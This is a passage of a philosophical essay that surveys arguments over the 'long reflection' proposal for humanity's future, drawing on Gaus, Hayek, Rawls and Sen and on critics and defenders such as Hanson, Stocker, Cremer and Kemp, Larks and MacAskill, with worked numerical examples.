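In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus compared the search for a just society to climbing in a mountain range. Each point represents a possible society, its height represents how just that society is, and similar societies are close together. He restated the argument in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (2018) with an example from Scott Page, whose theorem on diverse problem solvers he had adapted for the 2016 book.

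Suppose a society can run each of ten parts of its life by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. There are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible societies. If the parts don't affect one another, people can choose the best method for each part separately, which takes only 30 assessments. But if every part affects every other, changing one can alter how well the rest work, and people may have to assess all 59,049 combinations.

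A society with 100 interacting parts could take about 5 × 10⁴⁷ forms. A council that assessed a billion of them every second for a 10,000-year reflection would get through fewer than one in a billion billion billion. Real societies probably lie somewhere between these extremes, so the council could rule out whole groups of bad options at once, but it could not expect to find the best society by checking them all.

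Gaus gives invented scores for a society with four parts: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets do everything else, which scores 50. In the ideal, which scores 100, people vote on everything except private goods, which are left to the market. Letting people vote on public goods alone would bring the society closer to the ideal but lower its score to 40, because the rich would use their money to control the vote. Letting officials set incomes would raise the score to 60 but take the society further from the ideal. The society must therefore choose between improving now and moving closer to the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma The Choice and argues that it is almost certain to arise when a society has many parts that affect one another.

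He also argues that people can reliably judge only societies similar to their own. They have seen markets for private goods and votes on public spending, but nobody has seen incomes and jobs decided by vote across a whole economy. As a society approached its ideal, people would learn more about that ideal and probably change their minds about it. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, summarizes the advice as climbing the mountain you are on, because you probably can't see the highest one from there.

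This is a problem for a long reflection that seeks the best future for a galaxy, because a galactic society would be further than almost any other from the ones people know. Extra time would help only if people used it to try out unfamiliar arrangements, not just to discuss them.

### Why diversity helps and divides

Gaus thought people with different views could help one another search. Someone who regards official control of incomes as a step towards democratic control would place it on the way to the ideal. For her, the move from 50 to 60 brings society closer to its goal, so she doesn't face The Choice. Others might learn from her that their dilemma came partly from how they had arranged the options.

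But people who see the options so differently usually disagree about the goal as well, so Gaus dropped the Hong–Page theorem's assumption of shared values. As the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) summarizes his argument, members of a uniform society see few alternatives, while members of a diverse one see more but disagree about what to look for. A society diverse enough to explore the landscape well therefore has no shared ideal to work towards.

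Gaus thought people could learn from opponents they would never listen to, because ideas can pass through people in between. In his example, a radical atheist and an evangelical Christian each think the other is beyond reason. But the evangelical will talk to a Catholic scientist, who will talk to a broad-minded secular scientist, who will talk to the atheist.

This led him to reject Nozick's picture of like-minded communities. People who live only with those who share their idea of justice can put it into practice, but they lose contact with the people most likely to notice its mistakes. Gaus preferred overlapping groups. A professor may belong to a university that demands evidence, a church that doesn't, and a circle of vegetarians, and follow different rules in each. Such groups can also test new rules without converting everybody. Gaus cites the students of the 1960s, who adopted new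 rules about sex and eventually persuaded much of society. They had less success with property, where people find it hard to live together under different rules.

### The open society without a driver

Gaus, who died in 2020, developed this view in *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021). The book discusses three worries from Hayek: that an open society conflicts with people's deepest moral intuitions, that its rules are too complex for them to understand or justify, and that it has evolved beyond their power to govern it (Gaus's summary, quoted in Cafe Hayek 2022).

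Gaus was more hopeful than Hayek, especially about the first two worries. He thought humans had evolved to cooperate on fairly equal terms, not just to favour their own tribe. He also thought people could justify a society's rules to one another without a shared theory of justice, if each had their own reasons to accept them. The Niskanen Center describes this as vindicating the ideals of an open society "through grassroots exploration and consent". On the third, he mostly agreed with Hayek that nobody can steer a whole society towards a chosen goal, although people can solve particular problems together.

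If Gaus is right, a long reflection could not end with humanity carrying out a detailed plan, even if everyone agreed on one. His argument has less force against a ban on settlement ships. Stopping people from doing one particular thing is much easier than steering a society, and governments already restrict access to nuclear materials, though not perfectly.

### A town that gets stuck

Suppose a town is considering three changes: building trams, allowing blocks of flats and closing its centre to cars. The table gives an invented score out of 100 for each combination.

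| Trams | Flats | Car-free centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50 |
| Yes | No | No | 45 |
| No | Yes | No | 55 |
| No | No | Yes | 35 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 52 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 48 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 |

The trams run half empty without flats, and even when flats fill them, they get stuck behind cars unless the centre is closed to traffic. All three changes together work very well.

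A town that starts with none of them, and makes one change at a time only if the change raises its score, will allow flats and then stop at a score of 55, because adding trams would lower it to 52 and closing the centre would lower it to 40. The best arrangement is only two changes away, but the town will never reach it by this method.

Parallel experiments are one way to get past such a peak. If eight towns start from the eight different rows, and each keeps making whichever change raises its score most, five end at 80 and three at 55. The three towns at 55 can then copy the others. If all eight had started with none of the changes, they would all have stopped at 55. Gaus similarly recommends that manufacturers put most of their research teams to work on small improvements and a few on radical ideas. This supports MacAskill's wish for a diversity of cultures during the reflection, as long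 as the failures don't spread.

The other way is to tolerate losses for a while. A town with flats that was willing to lose three points could build trams, close the centre and reach 80. But after the first step, its residents would know only that things had got worse. A leader who promises that hardship will pay off can always ask for more time, so it helps to limit the loss and set a date for judging the result. Stockholm did this in 2006 with a charge for driving into the city. Most residents opposed the charge beforehand, but after a seven-month trial they narrowly voted to keep it.

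A seven-month trial is easy to accept because the people it makes worse off at first live to see the benefit. If crossing the dip took three generations, the middle one would suffer the loss without seeing the benefit, which is the kind of sacrifice Popper rejected. Like Popper's piecemeal reform, both methods also depend on people being able to undo a failed experiment, so they don't help with the irreversible steps that the long reflection would postpone.

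### What an ideal adds

A. John Simmons defends Rawls's use of ideals in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He argues that people can't tell which reforms count as progress towards justice until they know what they are trying to reach. A reform that reduces one injustice today may make it harder to remove others later. He replies to Sen's mountain analogy that the relative height of two lower peaks matters only if both are equally good places from which to reach the highest.

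The town example shows what he means. Flats alone score 55 and flats with trams score 52, so someone comparing only those two would choose flats alone. But flats with trams are one change away from an arrangement that scores 80, while flats alone are two changes away. A planner who knew this might reasonably prefer the lower score for now. Rawls also requires the steps to be morally permissible, so an ideal doesn't justify every step that might lead to it.

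Gaus would reply that the planner doesn't know that all three changes together would score 80. If their true score were 30, the town would have given up three points to move towards a much worse result. The usefulness of an ideal therefore depends on how much people know about it, and they know much more about towns with trams than about galactic civilisations.

The conflict between nearby gains and a distant ideal may also be less common than Gaus suggests, since people can often make a local improvement that also brings them closer to the ideal. Wiens (2017) warns that a metaphor like navigation can hide parts of a subject as well as reveal them. Gaus replied that his landscape is a formal model and no longer a metaphor. His mathematics may well be sound, but nobody has measured how strongly the parts of a real society interact, so nobody knows how rugged its landscape is.

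A defender of the long reflection can draw on Simmons without claiming to know the ideal in detail. Even a rough idea of which futures might be very good would help people see which of today's choices would rule them out. Such an idea is close to what Ord asks for, which is confidence about the general direction.

### What counts as an improvement

The town's scores settled in advance what counted as better, but real residents would disagree about that. A driver who hated the car-free centre might give the last row 20 points instead of 80, so she would think the town peaked at 55 and then declined.

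Sen accepted that people can't always rank two options. In his best-known example, three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is too poor to have any other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thought each child had a serious claim. But he also thought people could agree on many other comparisons, for example that preventing a famine is better than allowing one.

An approach that relies only on comparisons everyone accepts can rank fewer options as the number of standards grows. If five standards ranked two options independently, each equally likely to favour either one, all five would give the same ranking only one time in 16, and ten standards would do so one time in 512. Real standards overlap much more, which is why nearly everyone opposes famines, but many proposed reforms would still be better by one standard and worse by another. *On Sen on comparative justice*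 adds that if values are as plural as Sen thinks, justice is only one of them. Even a complete ranking of societies by justice would then not show which was better overall.

One response is to judge a society by its ability to change and correct itself, for instance by how freely people can criticize its institutions or try alternatives. That seems less controversial than ranking ways of life, but a society can adapt quickly and still get worse. American cotton planters responded effectively to new machines and growing demand, and the number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

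Anyone who calls a society "well placed to improve" therefore needs some standard of improvement, as does MacAskill when he describes viatopia as on track for a near-best future. The standard can be much less ambitious than a description of the best future. People in a long reflection could try to agree on such a standard without deciding what the best future is, but they would still face some of the hardest questions in ethics. For example, during the twentieth century, people became much richer and lived much longer, while the number of animals in factory farms rose from almost none to billions. Whether the world improved over that century depends partly on how much those animals matter.

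## The first direct objections to the long reflection (2020 to 2023)

Mill, Hayek and Gaus never commented on the long reflection. The first critics who did worried less about whether moral questions have answers than about what it would take to make everyone wait for the answers.

### Stocker on restraint

Stocker published his objections on his blog in August 2020, five months after Ord's book came out. He doubted that humanity could reach a long reflection, that it could keep one going, and that the reflection would find the best future.

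Stocker didn't see how humanity could eliminate existential risks without making major, irreversible decisions. He thought eliminating them would require very different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power. Setting up a global government is hard to undo, so humanity would have to make one of its biggest choices before the long reflection, the period set aside for thinking about such choices.

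To keep the reflection going, many people would have to give up gains that were within their reach. Stocker concluded that somebody would need the power to stop them from acting in their own rational self-interest, and that the institutions with this power would be authoritarian. That is a quick step, since democracies also stop people from doing profitable things, such as dumping waste in rivers. But a law against dumping can survive a few offenders. Suppose there are 200 countries, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of sending out settlers. The chance that at least one of them does so within 10,000 years is

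1 − (1 − 0.000001)²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. A ban that can never fail needs much closer supervision than an ordinary law, so Stocker's fear is reasonable, although watching launch sites is less oppressive than watching everyone.

Stocker also thought that people couldn't solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. In a 2019 talk, Ord had said that the reflection would draw on science, engineering, economics and political theory as well as philosophy. Drawing on those fields would help with any lack of expertise among the philosophers, but not with a lack of experience of living in different ways.

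### Humanity as one agent

Stocker worried about conflicts between people, which Ord's framing of the problem leaves out. In the same talk, Ord recommended looking at ethics from the perspective of humanity as a whole, including past and future generations. In *The Precipice* he explained that this meant treating humanity as a coherent agent and asking what people would do if they were sufficiently coordinated and had humanity's long-term interest at heart.

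This perspective can reveal problems that governments neglect. Ord told Fitch that most of the people affected by today's policies can't vote, usually because they haven't been born, and he suggested reserving seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for people who would represent them. But it also assumes the coordination that Stocker doubted. Ord said in his talk that war and illness may upend individual lives, but that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control". This is true in the sense that there would be no wars if nobody fought. But no person or government can make that choice for everyone, and Stocker feared what it would take to create a government that could.

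Ord doesn't want a world state either. He wrote in *The Precipice* that a single point of control over the world could increase existential risk, because it might lead to totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guessed that humanity would be safer with the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to keep one or two countries from endangering everybody's future.

### Hanson on ordinary change

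In October 2021 Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". He pointed out that many small decisions are correlated and can add up, within a few decades, to changes that a society would find extremely hard to reverse.

Suppose parents in a small country decide, one family at a time, to speak English to their children to help the children find work. Two generations later, hardly anyone speaks the old language at home. Any family could have chosen differently. The country could still revive the language, as Zionists did with Hebrew, but reviving Hebrew took decades of determined effort.

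Hanson argued that preventing this sort of change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Governments have to control about 12,000 warheads to prevent a nuclear war, but somebody would have to control what parents say to their children to save the language. Hanson thought coordination on this scale would deserve to be called world government.

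He also thought that people living under the long reflection would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and the reflection might go on forever.

This possibility greatly increases the expected loss from waiting. In *The precipice*, Ord puts the loss from a 10,000-year delay at only 0.0002% of humanity's potential. But if the wait has a 1% chance of never ending, and an endless wait would forfeit nearly everything, the expected loss is about 1%, or 5,000 times Ord's figure. The long reflection could still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an equally bad lock-in by more than one percentage point.

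Hanson allowed that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so he mainly objects to the strong version of the proposal. Ord wants humanity to postpone only bold actions that could lock in much of the future, and losing a language wouldn't be one of them.

However, Ord's examples of such actions include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt new biological forms. These changes would probably result from millions of separate decisions by parents and patients. Constraints on one or two countries might stop a starship, but they wouldn't prevent these decisions. Ord suggested his bare minimum as a way to reach existential security, and a reflection that postponed everything on his list would need a good deal more.

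### Replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

Hanson's post led to a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter agreed that the long reflection sounded rather dystopian but thought the alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity, were worse. Another replied that the reflection is only supposed to start after humanity has dealt with such dangers, so it can't save us from them. This commenter added that waiting might even be dangerous because, if most disasters are local, a civilisation that stays in one solar system for thousands of years is easier to destroy than one that has spread out.

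This seems right, so defenders of the long reflection can't count preventing extinction among its benefits. They have to show that a civilisation that was already safe would still be likely to make a terrible mistake about values.

In another reply, a commenter argued that Hanson disagreed about values, not facts. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson had described a future society of "ems", software copies of human brains that spend most of their time working. The commenter argued that Hanson didn't want the future to go well by anything like present human values, so he had little reason to like a plan meant to achieve that. Hanson answered that he does have values, and that the age of em would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does. He preferred even an unconstrained age of em to an eternal long reflection.

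The difference in values is real, but it doesn't answer Hanson's argument. How much supervision it would take to prevent gradual change is a factual question, and so is whether a veto could make the wait permanent. Someone horrified by ems could agree with him about both. Values matter when people compare a permanent reflection with what would happen without it.

Two commenters thought Hanson underestimated how well people cope with stasis, since technology barely changed for most of human history. But people in the Stone Age weren't holding back from inventions they knew how to make. And if people cope that well with a static world, they are more likely to stay in it, which was one of Hanson's worries.

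The most successful reply was that the long reflection could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and forbid only those that cannot be reversed even in principle. Hanson responded that reversibility depends on how much difficulty one will accept, and that if any amount is acceptable, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible.

He is right that the line is blurry, but physics makes some cases clear. Suppose a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light, and the government that sent it changes its mind a year later. A radio message ordering the probe to turn back would take 99 years to reach it, and nobody could force it to turn back.

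A ban on launches like this would need inspectors at launch sites but not in people's homes, so it avoids most of Hanson's objection about world government. But people would go on changing their bodies, languages and attitudes throughout the reflection, so the values they brought to the final decision might have drifted for reasons unrelated to good arguments.

Even limited bans may fail when people badly want what is banned. One commenter found it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while spending thousands of years forbidding anything that extended life beyond age 120, until humanity had decided whether it wanted an ageless society. The commenter thought delay was more feasible for technologies that are very expensive and don't clearly benefit their developers. Early interstellar settlement fits that description fairly well.

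### Who decides what humanity needs protecting from

In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp, two researchers from institutes that study existential risk, criticized how their field defines the term. Their paper, *Democratising Risk* (2021), is mainly about the field in general, but they also object directly to the long reflection.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach to existential risk "techno-utopian" and say that it rests on three beliefs: that there is value in exploring ways of being that go beyond the human (transhumanism), that the goal is to maximize total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that people should often choose whatever is best for the far future (strong longtermism). They doubt that many people accept this combination, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians.

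Their main objection to the long reflection concerns its place in Ord's plan, in which humanity first becomes secure and then works out what its potential is. But Ord defines an existential risk as a threat to that potential, so it is hard to see how people could know they were secure before they had reflected.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, as a partial answer, that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever else they value. Other risks are more contentious. To prevent a dystopia, people have to decide which societies are dystopian. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. Slowing technology may seem a sensible precaution to some people but a disaster to a transhumanist.

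A defender could respond by limiting the first phase to preventing extinction and anything else that would stop people from reflecting at all. That would include a permanent tyranny, because its subjects couldn't discuss alternatives, but it might not include a permanent return to foraging. This narrower aim wouldn't be perfectly neutral, since some people don't want open discussion, but it would leave far fewer disputed values to settle in advance.

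Cremer and Kemp also quote Ord's remark that "we will have time to think" once humanity is safe, and ask who "we" are. Most researchers in the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding came from a few very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp object to such a small group having privileged influence over which risks humanity takes.

They worry in particular that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which led the United States to greatly expand official secrecy and to give one person the power to launch an attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. Their argument makes Stocker's fear of authoritarian institutions more concrete, and suggests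 that such institutions could emerge in Ord's first phase, before any reflection had started.

But Cremer and Kemp also give an example that helps the defenders. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply lines. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. Governments can therefore sometimes give up a technology without a world government or mass surveillance. But weather modification may have been unusually easy to give up if it never worked very well.

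Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss which futures people prefer, and ordinary citizens to approve policies on existential risk. One of their reasons is that diverse groups make better judgements, for which they cite Hong and Page's theorem. The theorem is weak support here because it assumes that everybody already agrees about what is valuable. A better reason is that voters are unlikely to tolerate policies that could kill a large part of the electorate. But they might accept a policy whose victims would be born in 500 years, so an assembly might also need someone like Ord's representatives of future people.

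Cremer and Kemp conclude that humanity can't safely wait for a long reflection, and that reducing the risks themselves requires open democracy and collective deliberation. Ord had said in 2019 that beginning to reflect now wouldn't hurt but wasn't the most urgent task. Both sides want people to discuss the future together, but they disagree about whether most of that discussion can wait until humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp have the better case wherever becoming safe means choosing between values.

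### Whether a static society would think well

In a 2022 essay, Larks makes an argument about incentives that supports Stocker's doubt about philosophy in a vacuum. Larks considers a version of the long reflection that also stops economic growth, and admits that MacAskill may not have this version in mind.

Larks argues that people who misunderstood reality have usually suffered for it. Tribes that couldn't hunt went hungry, and badly run firms lost money. If a long reflection removed most of these pressures, ideas would spread more easily for bad reasons, for instance because they were fun to believe or because believers shunned doubters.

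Growth also allows everybody to do better at once. If average income grows by 2% a year, everyone's income can double in 35 years. In an economy that never grows, one person's income can double only if other people's incomes fall. Larks expects people in such a society to put their effort into politics instead of production. They would decide that they deserved a larger share and then look for moral arguments to support it.

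In his book, MacAskill suggests discouraging lying and brainwashing during the reflection, especially by people in political office. Larks thinks subtler failings would do more damage, such as researchers rerunning an analysis until it gives the answer they expected.

Larks also doubts that migration would reveal which societies are better. Suppose one country raises many children, and its neighbour raises none and is slightly happier as a result. People would move to the childless country, which would look like the better society even though it couldn't survive without the other.

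One objection is that people learn from hunger and competition how the world works, not what is right. Larks answers that some moral questions depend on facts, such as what happens when people have more freedom, and that solving practical problems trains people to reason carefully, which they can then do in ethics too.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Larks's example is Japan, which mostly shut itself off from the world between the 1630s and the 1850s and, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance as a result. But Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates all lived in economies that barely grew by modern standards. They also lived among states that often fought one another, so rivalry may have mattered more than growth. A long reflection with many independent societies could keep some rivalry, ideally without war.

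Japan's isolation may be better evidence for Hanson. It ended after the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that the country open its ports. If the whole world were in a long reflection, there would be no outsiders to end it.

A commenter on Larks's essay suggested that people might form quite different values if they did their reflecting after humanity had dealt with its most urgent problems, because people often become committed altruists out of desperation about the state of the world. The commenter didn't consider this good or bad in itself. If the commenter is right, removing pressure would change the values people form as well as how well they reason.

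Larks concludes that moral inquiry should happen alongside economic growth and interstellar settlement, not before them. The argument is much stronger for growth than for settlement. People could postpone interstellar settlement while they kept trading, inventing and competing on Earth, and they would still face most of the pressures Larks values. Goldstein and Salib later made a separate case that includes growth.

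### Crary's attack on longtermism

Crary (2023) is the most hostile of these critics, though she doesn't discuss the long reflection. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that longtermists don't examine the economic system that causes much of the world's suffering, and that this helps explain why rich donors like them. She also objects that large private foundations, helped by tax exemptions, can shape public life while hardly answering to the public.

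These complaints are about a movement and its money. They would apply to the long reflection only if the same donors paid for it or set its agenda, which could happen. But someone could accept everything Crary says about philanthropy and still want humanity to think carefully before settling the galaxy.

Her criticism of longtermists' method is more relevant to the proposal. She thinks they try to measure well-being from a detached point of view, from which nobody can recognise injustice. To understand what anti-racist or feminist movements are protesting against, for example, a person needs to know the history of the institutions involved. If she is right, a long reflection that relied on abstract comparisons of well-being could last for thousands of years and still miss the same injustices.

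Crary also thinks this method creates false problems. Philosophers who study population ethics ask whether adding another happy person makes the world better, and she thinks they should dissolve such puzzles rather than try to solve them. The long reflection would presumably spend a lot of time on this question, which in her view has no answer. But people deciding whether to settle the galaxy would also be deciding whether trillions more people would live. Even if they agreed with Crary that the abstract question had no answer, they would still have to choose, and they would need some reason for their choice.

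## How defenders made the proposal more liberal and less centralized (2022 to 2026)

MacAskill was revising the proposal while the critics were writing. In 2018 he had imagined ten billion people working on a single research project. His 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, still presents the long reflection as an ideal, but also describes a "morally exploratory world" of many different societies, in which people choose where to live and the better societies win out over time. In later essays he no longer expected everyone to agree in the end.

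### The morally exploratory world

Charter cities, which have their own laws, are one way to produce variety. Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022) quotes a passage in which MacAskill imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist charter cities, and suggests that people could learn from experience which works best. He also wants fairly free migration, and free speech so that good ideas can spread. He denies that a society is better because it grows faster or has more children, since he thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy.

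The book also bears on Larks's question about whether the reflection would stop economic growth. According to Reason, MacAskill thinks an end to growth would be unsustainable, and compares civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if he stops. Since the climber is safe at the summit, the comparison supports growth until humanity is secure, and the long reflection begins only after that.

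Quillette objects to using cities where people live as laboratories. The objection is weak for adults who move to an anarchist city because they want to try it, as Mill would have let them, but stronger for their children. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) complains that MacAskill shows little interest in institutions, and that the only political experiment he mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China. Those cities made the world more varied, but their residents couldn't vote out the government running the experiment.

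Someone would also have to preserve this variety. MacAskill suggests limiting how populous any one country may become, and accepts that humanity must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, which he calls the lock-in paradox. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson welcomes the experiments but objects to the limits. He argues that a body strong enough to restrain competition between nations could take control and lock in everyone's values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than through competition alone. The 2022 version gives people more freedom to live differently, but it still seems to need a central power to protect that freedom.

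### Whether people would converge

MacAskill once hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view. He and Fin Moorhouse argue against counting on this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

They start from a claim they defended in an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value within humanity's reach. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small, distant island, which a crew is unlikely to reach by accident. They therefore ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and also want to act on it.

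People's agreement today is weak evidence that they would agree after reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, partly because these help with almost any goal. A hedonist and a person who thinks people should get what they want would both cure malaria. With far better technology, the hedonist might create minds that feel constant bliss and have hardly any desires, and the other person might see little value in those minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk, in which two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

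Past moral progress doesn't reassure them either. People judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards those values. Some of the agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church, for instance, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Their main argument is meant to work whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may well strike most people as strange or even alien, and people who learned it might not want to act on it. If there aren't, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

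The claim that people need to agree in so much detail depends heavily on only a narrow range of possible futures being very good. Someone who thinks, as Raz did, that there are many good and incompatible ways of life may doubt this claim, because if many different futures are about equally good, humanity could disagree a great deal and still end up with one of them.

### Trade between value systems

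MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely that some people will find the correct view and then trade with everyone else.

Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies to settle, and a large group controls 99% of each while a small group controls the other 1%. The large group mostly wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way. It values the Milky Way at 99.9 points and the other 999 galaxies at 0.1 points in total. The small group wants as many happy beings as possible and values every galaxy at 0.1 points. Without trade, the large group scores 99 and the small group scores 1. If the small group gives up its share of the Milky Way in return for all the other galaxies, both groups score 99.9.

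Trade helps much less if the large group also wants every galaxy and would fill them with something the small group considers worthless. The small group then has little to offer and stays at about 1. The two groups might still find a use for the galaxies that suits both, such as creating beings who are very blissful and very wise, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would often work when each side wants something very specific.

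Threats could also ruin the bargain. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If spending on causing suffering does 50 times as much harm as equal spending on happiness does good, carrying out threats with 2% of all resources would cancel the good done with the other 98%. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all the parties would agree to a legal system that prevented this, or that such a system would last.

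Trade may also fail if a few people hold all the power, because it is then less likely that any of them will bargain for the correct view. And a majority could ban something that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly.

In his 2022 book, MacAskill thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in the essay raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. So although he regards compromise as the most promising route, he does not expect it to achieve most of what is possible.

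A bargain of this kind needs much less agreement than Ord's final answer, and it resembles Nozick's framework. But it isn't especially democratic, because the risk of bans is a reason to limit what majorities may decide, and the terms of a trade depend on what each side starts with. Animals and people with nothing to offer do well only if somebody with resources cares about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) to make unbreakable contracts possible. That would solve the problem of trust, but a contract that divided up the galaxies would also bind the signers' descendants, and Jefferson would have called enforcing it on them an act of force.

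### Starting with a month

People would need time to work out a bargain, and somebody would have to prevent irreversible steps until then. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, published in October 2025, suggests starting with a very short wait and letting the people involved decide whether to extend it.

A period of reflection could be extended in stages, in the same way that a tyranny could become permanent. A world government that could secure its power for only ten years might use them to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure 40 more. Similarly, the country that leads in AI might pause development for a month, then extend the pause if a month wasn't enough. Or it might invite every country to a convention, with one month to write a constitution covering matters such as who may use the resources of space. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then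 renegotiate.

This would be far easier to begin than a wait of centuries. It might also last better than a ban that every generation has to renew, if the extensions get longer. If the first period is one month and each extension is twice as long as the period before it, 16 extensions bring the total to nearly 11,000 years. If each vote has a 99% chance of passing, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 extensions pass, compared with 2% for 399 renewals of the ban. But the final period alone would last about 5,500 years, so most of the people who lived through the wait would never vote on it. Shorter extensions would give them a vote but make it much more likely that some vote would fail.

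In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compared this approach to the US Constitutional Convention, because it would set a process that allows experiments and leave the outcome open. The delegates of 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation but wrote a new constitution. A convention that can extend its own mandate could do a lot of good, or it could behave like the world government that keeps securing a few more decades, and the difference might be hard to see in the early rounds.

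### When more thought is worth its cost

At the end of each month, the delegates would have to decide whether to keep thinking. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) proved that in this sort of decision, a person who is unsure of her values and loses nothing by thinking should expect to do better by clarifying them before she acts.

In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. They expect to split or fight over it until they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni also show that two bargainers should both expect to gain from clarifying what they want, and that the gains are largest when their priorities are most opposed. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope for trade between groups that want different things.

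The main theorem is about one person. Let *U*₀ be the value she gives to her best current option. By thinking harder, she divides this option into two more precise versions, worth *u*₁ and *u*₂. She doesn't know these values in advance, but she doesn't expect the option to look better or worse on average once she has thought about it. If *q* is the probability that the option would turn out to be version 1, then

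*U*₀ = E[*q u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂]

Having drawn the distinction, she can choose the better version instead of accepting a mixture. As long as there is some chance that the two versions differ in value,

E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > *U*₀

Suppose humanity values settling the galaxy at 60 and staying on Earth at 50. It then distinguishes settling under a shared constitution from settling without one, and finds that one is worth 80 and the other 40. If it had no idea beforehand which was which, 60 was a reasonable estimate, but it can now get 80 by choosing the better version.

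The result changes if thinking also loses something. Suppose successive rounds of thought gain 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If each round also loses 4 points, humanity should stop after three, and if each loses 25, it should never start. The theorem therefore gives no reason to wait for centuries unless waiting loses little. A great deal of thinking would be justified if delay loses only what Ord estimates, but much less if there is even a small chance that the wait never ends, as Hanson feared.

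The theorem also assumes that whoever picks the better version can carry it out. A person usually can, but Gaus doubted that anyone can steer a whole society. Humanity might choose a shared constitution and fail to establish it. London and Mohseni confine their model to people who make their existing values more precise, so it doesn't cover experiences that change what a person wants.

### Viatopia

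In a January 2026 essay, also published by Forethought as *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill explained viatopia, his intermediate stage on the way to a near-best future. He mentions the long reflection, Nozick's framework and his own morally exploratory world as candidates for this stage. He compares a society in viatopia to lost adventurers who climb to higher ground to see where they are, before they know where they should go.

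MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism and protopianism. He rejects utopianism because every generation has had confident ideas of perfection that its descendants found appalling, and he expects the same of today's ideals. He sees much merit in protopianism, in which he includes Popper's piecemeal reform, but thinks it gives people no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. For example, people may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and more secure first.

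To describe viatopia, he adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

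It would also need to be able to steer. MacAskill's provisional conditions for this include keeping a wide variety of futures possible and helping people reflect on their values. He also wants better arguments to win over time in collective discussions, decisions to help people get what they value, and these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also thinks that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that solving these problems would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that convinced everybody. His point about disagreement resembles Waldron's complaint that people disagree about procedures as much as about outcomes. It counts most against the last condition, because a society that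 protected its way of choosing between arguments would also protect one side's view of what a good argument is.

Another commenter, David Mathers, noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. The omission is surprising because MacAskill and Moorhouse had treated concentrated power as a serious obstacle five months earlier.

### Whether "near-best" brings back an endpoint

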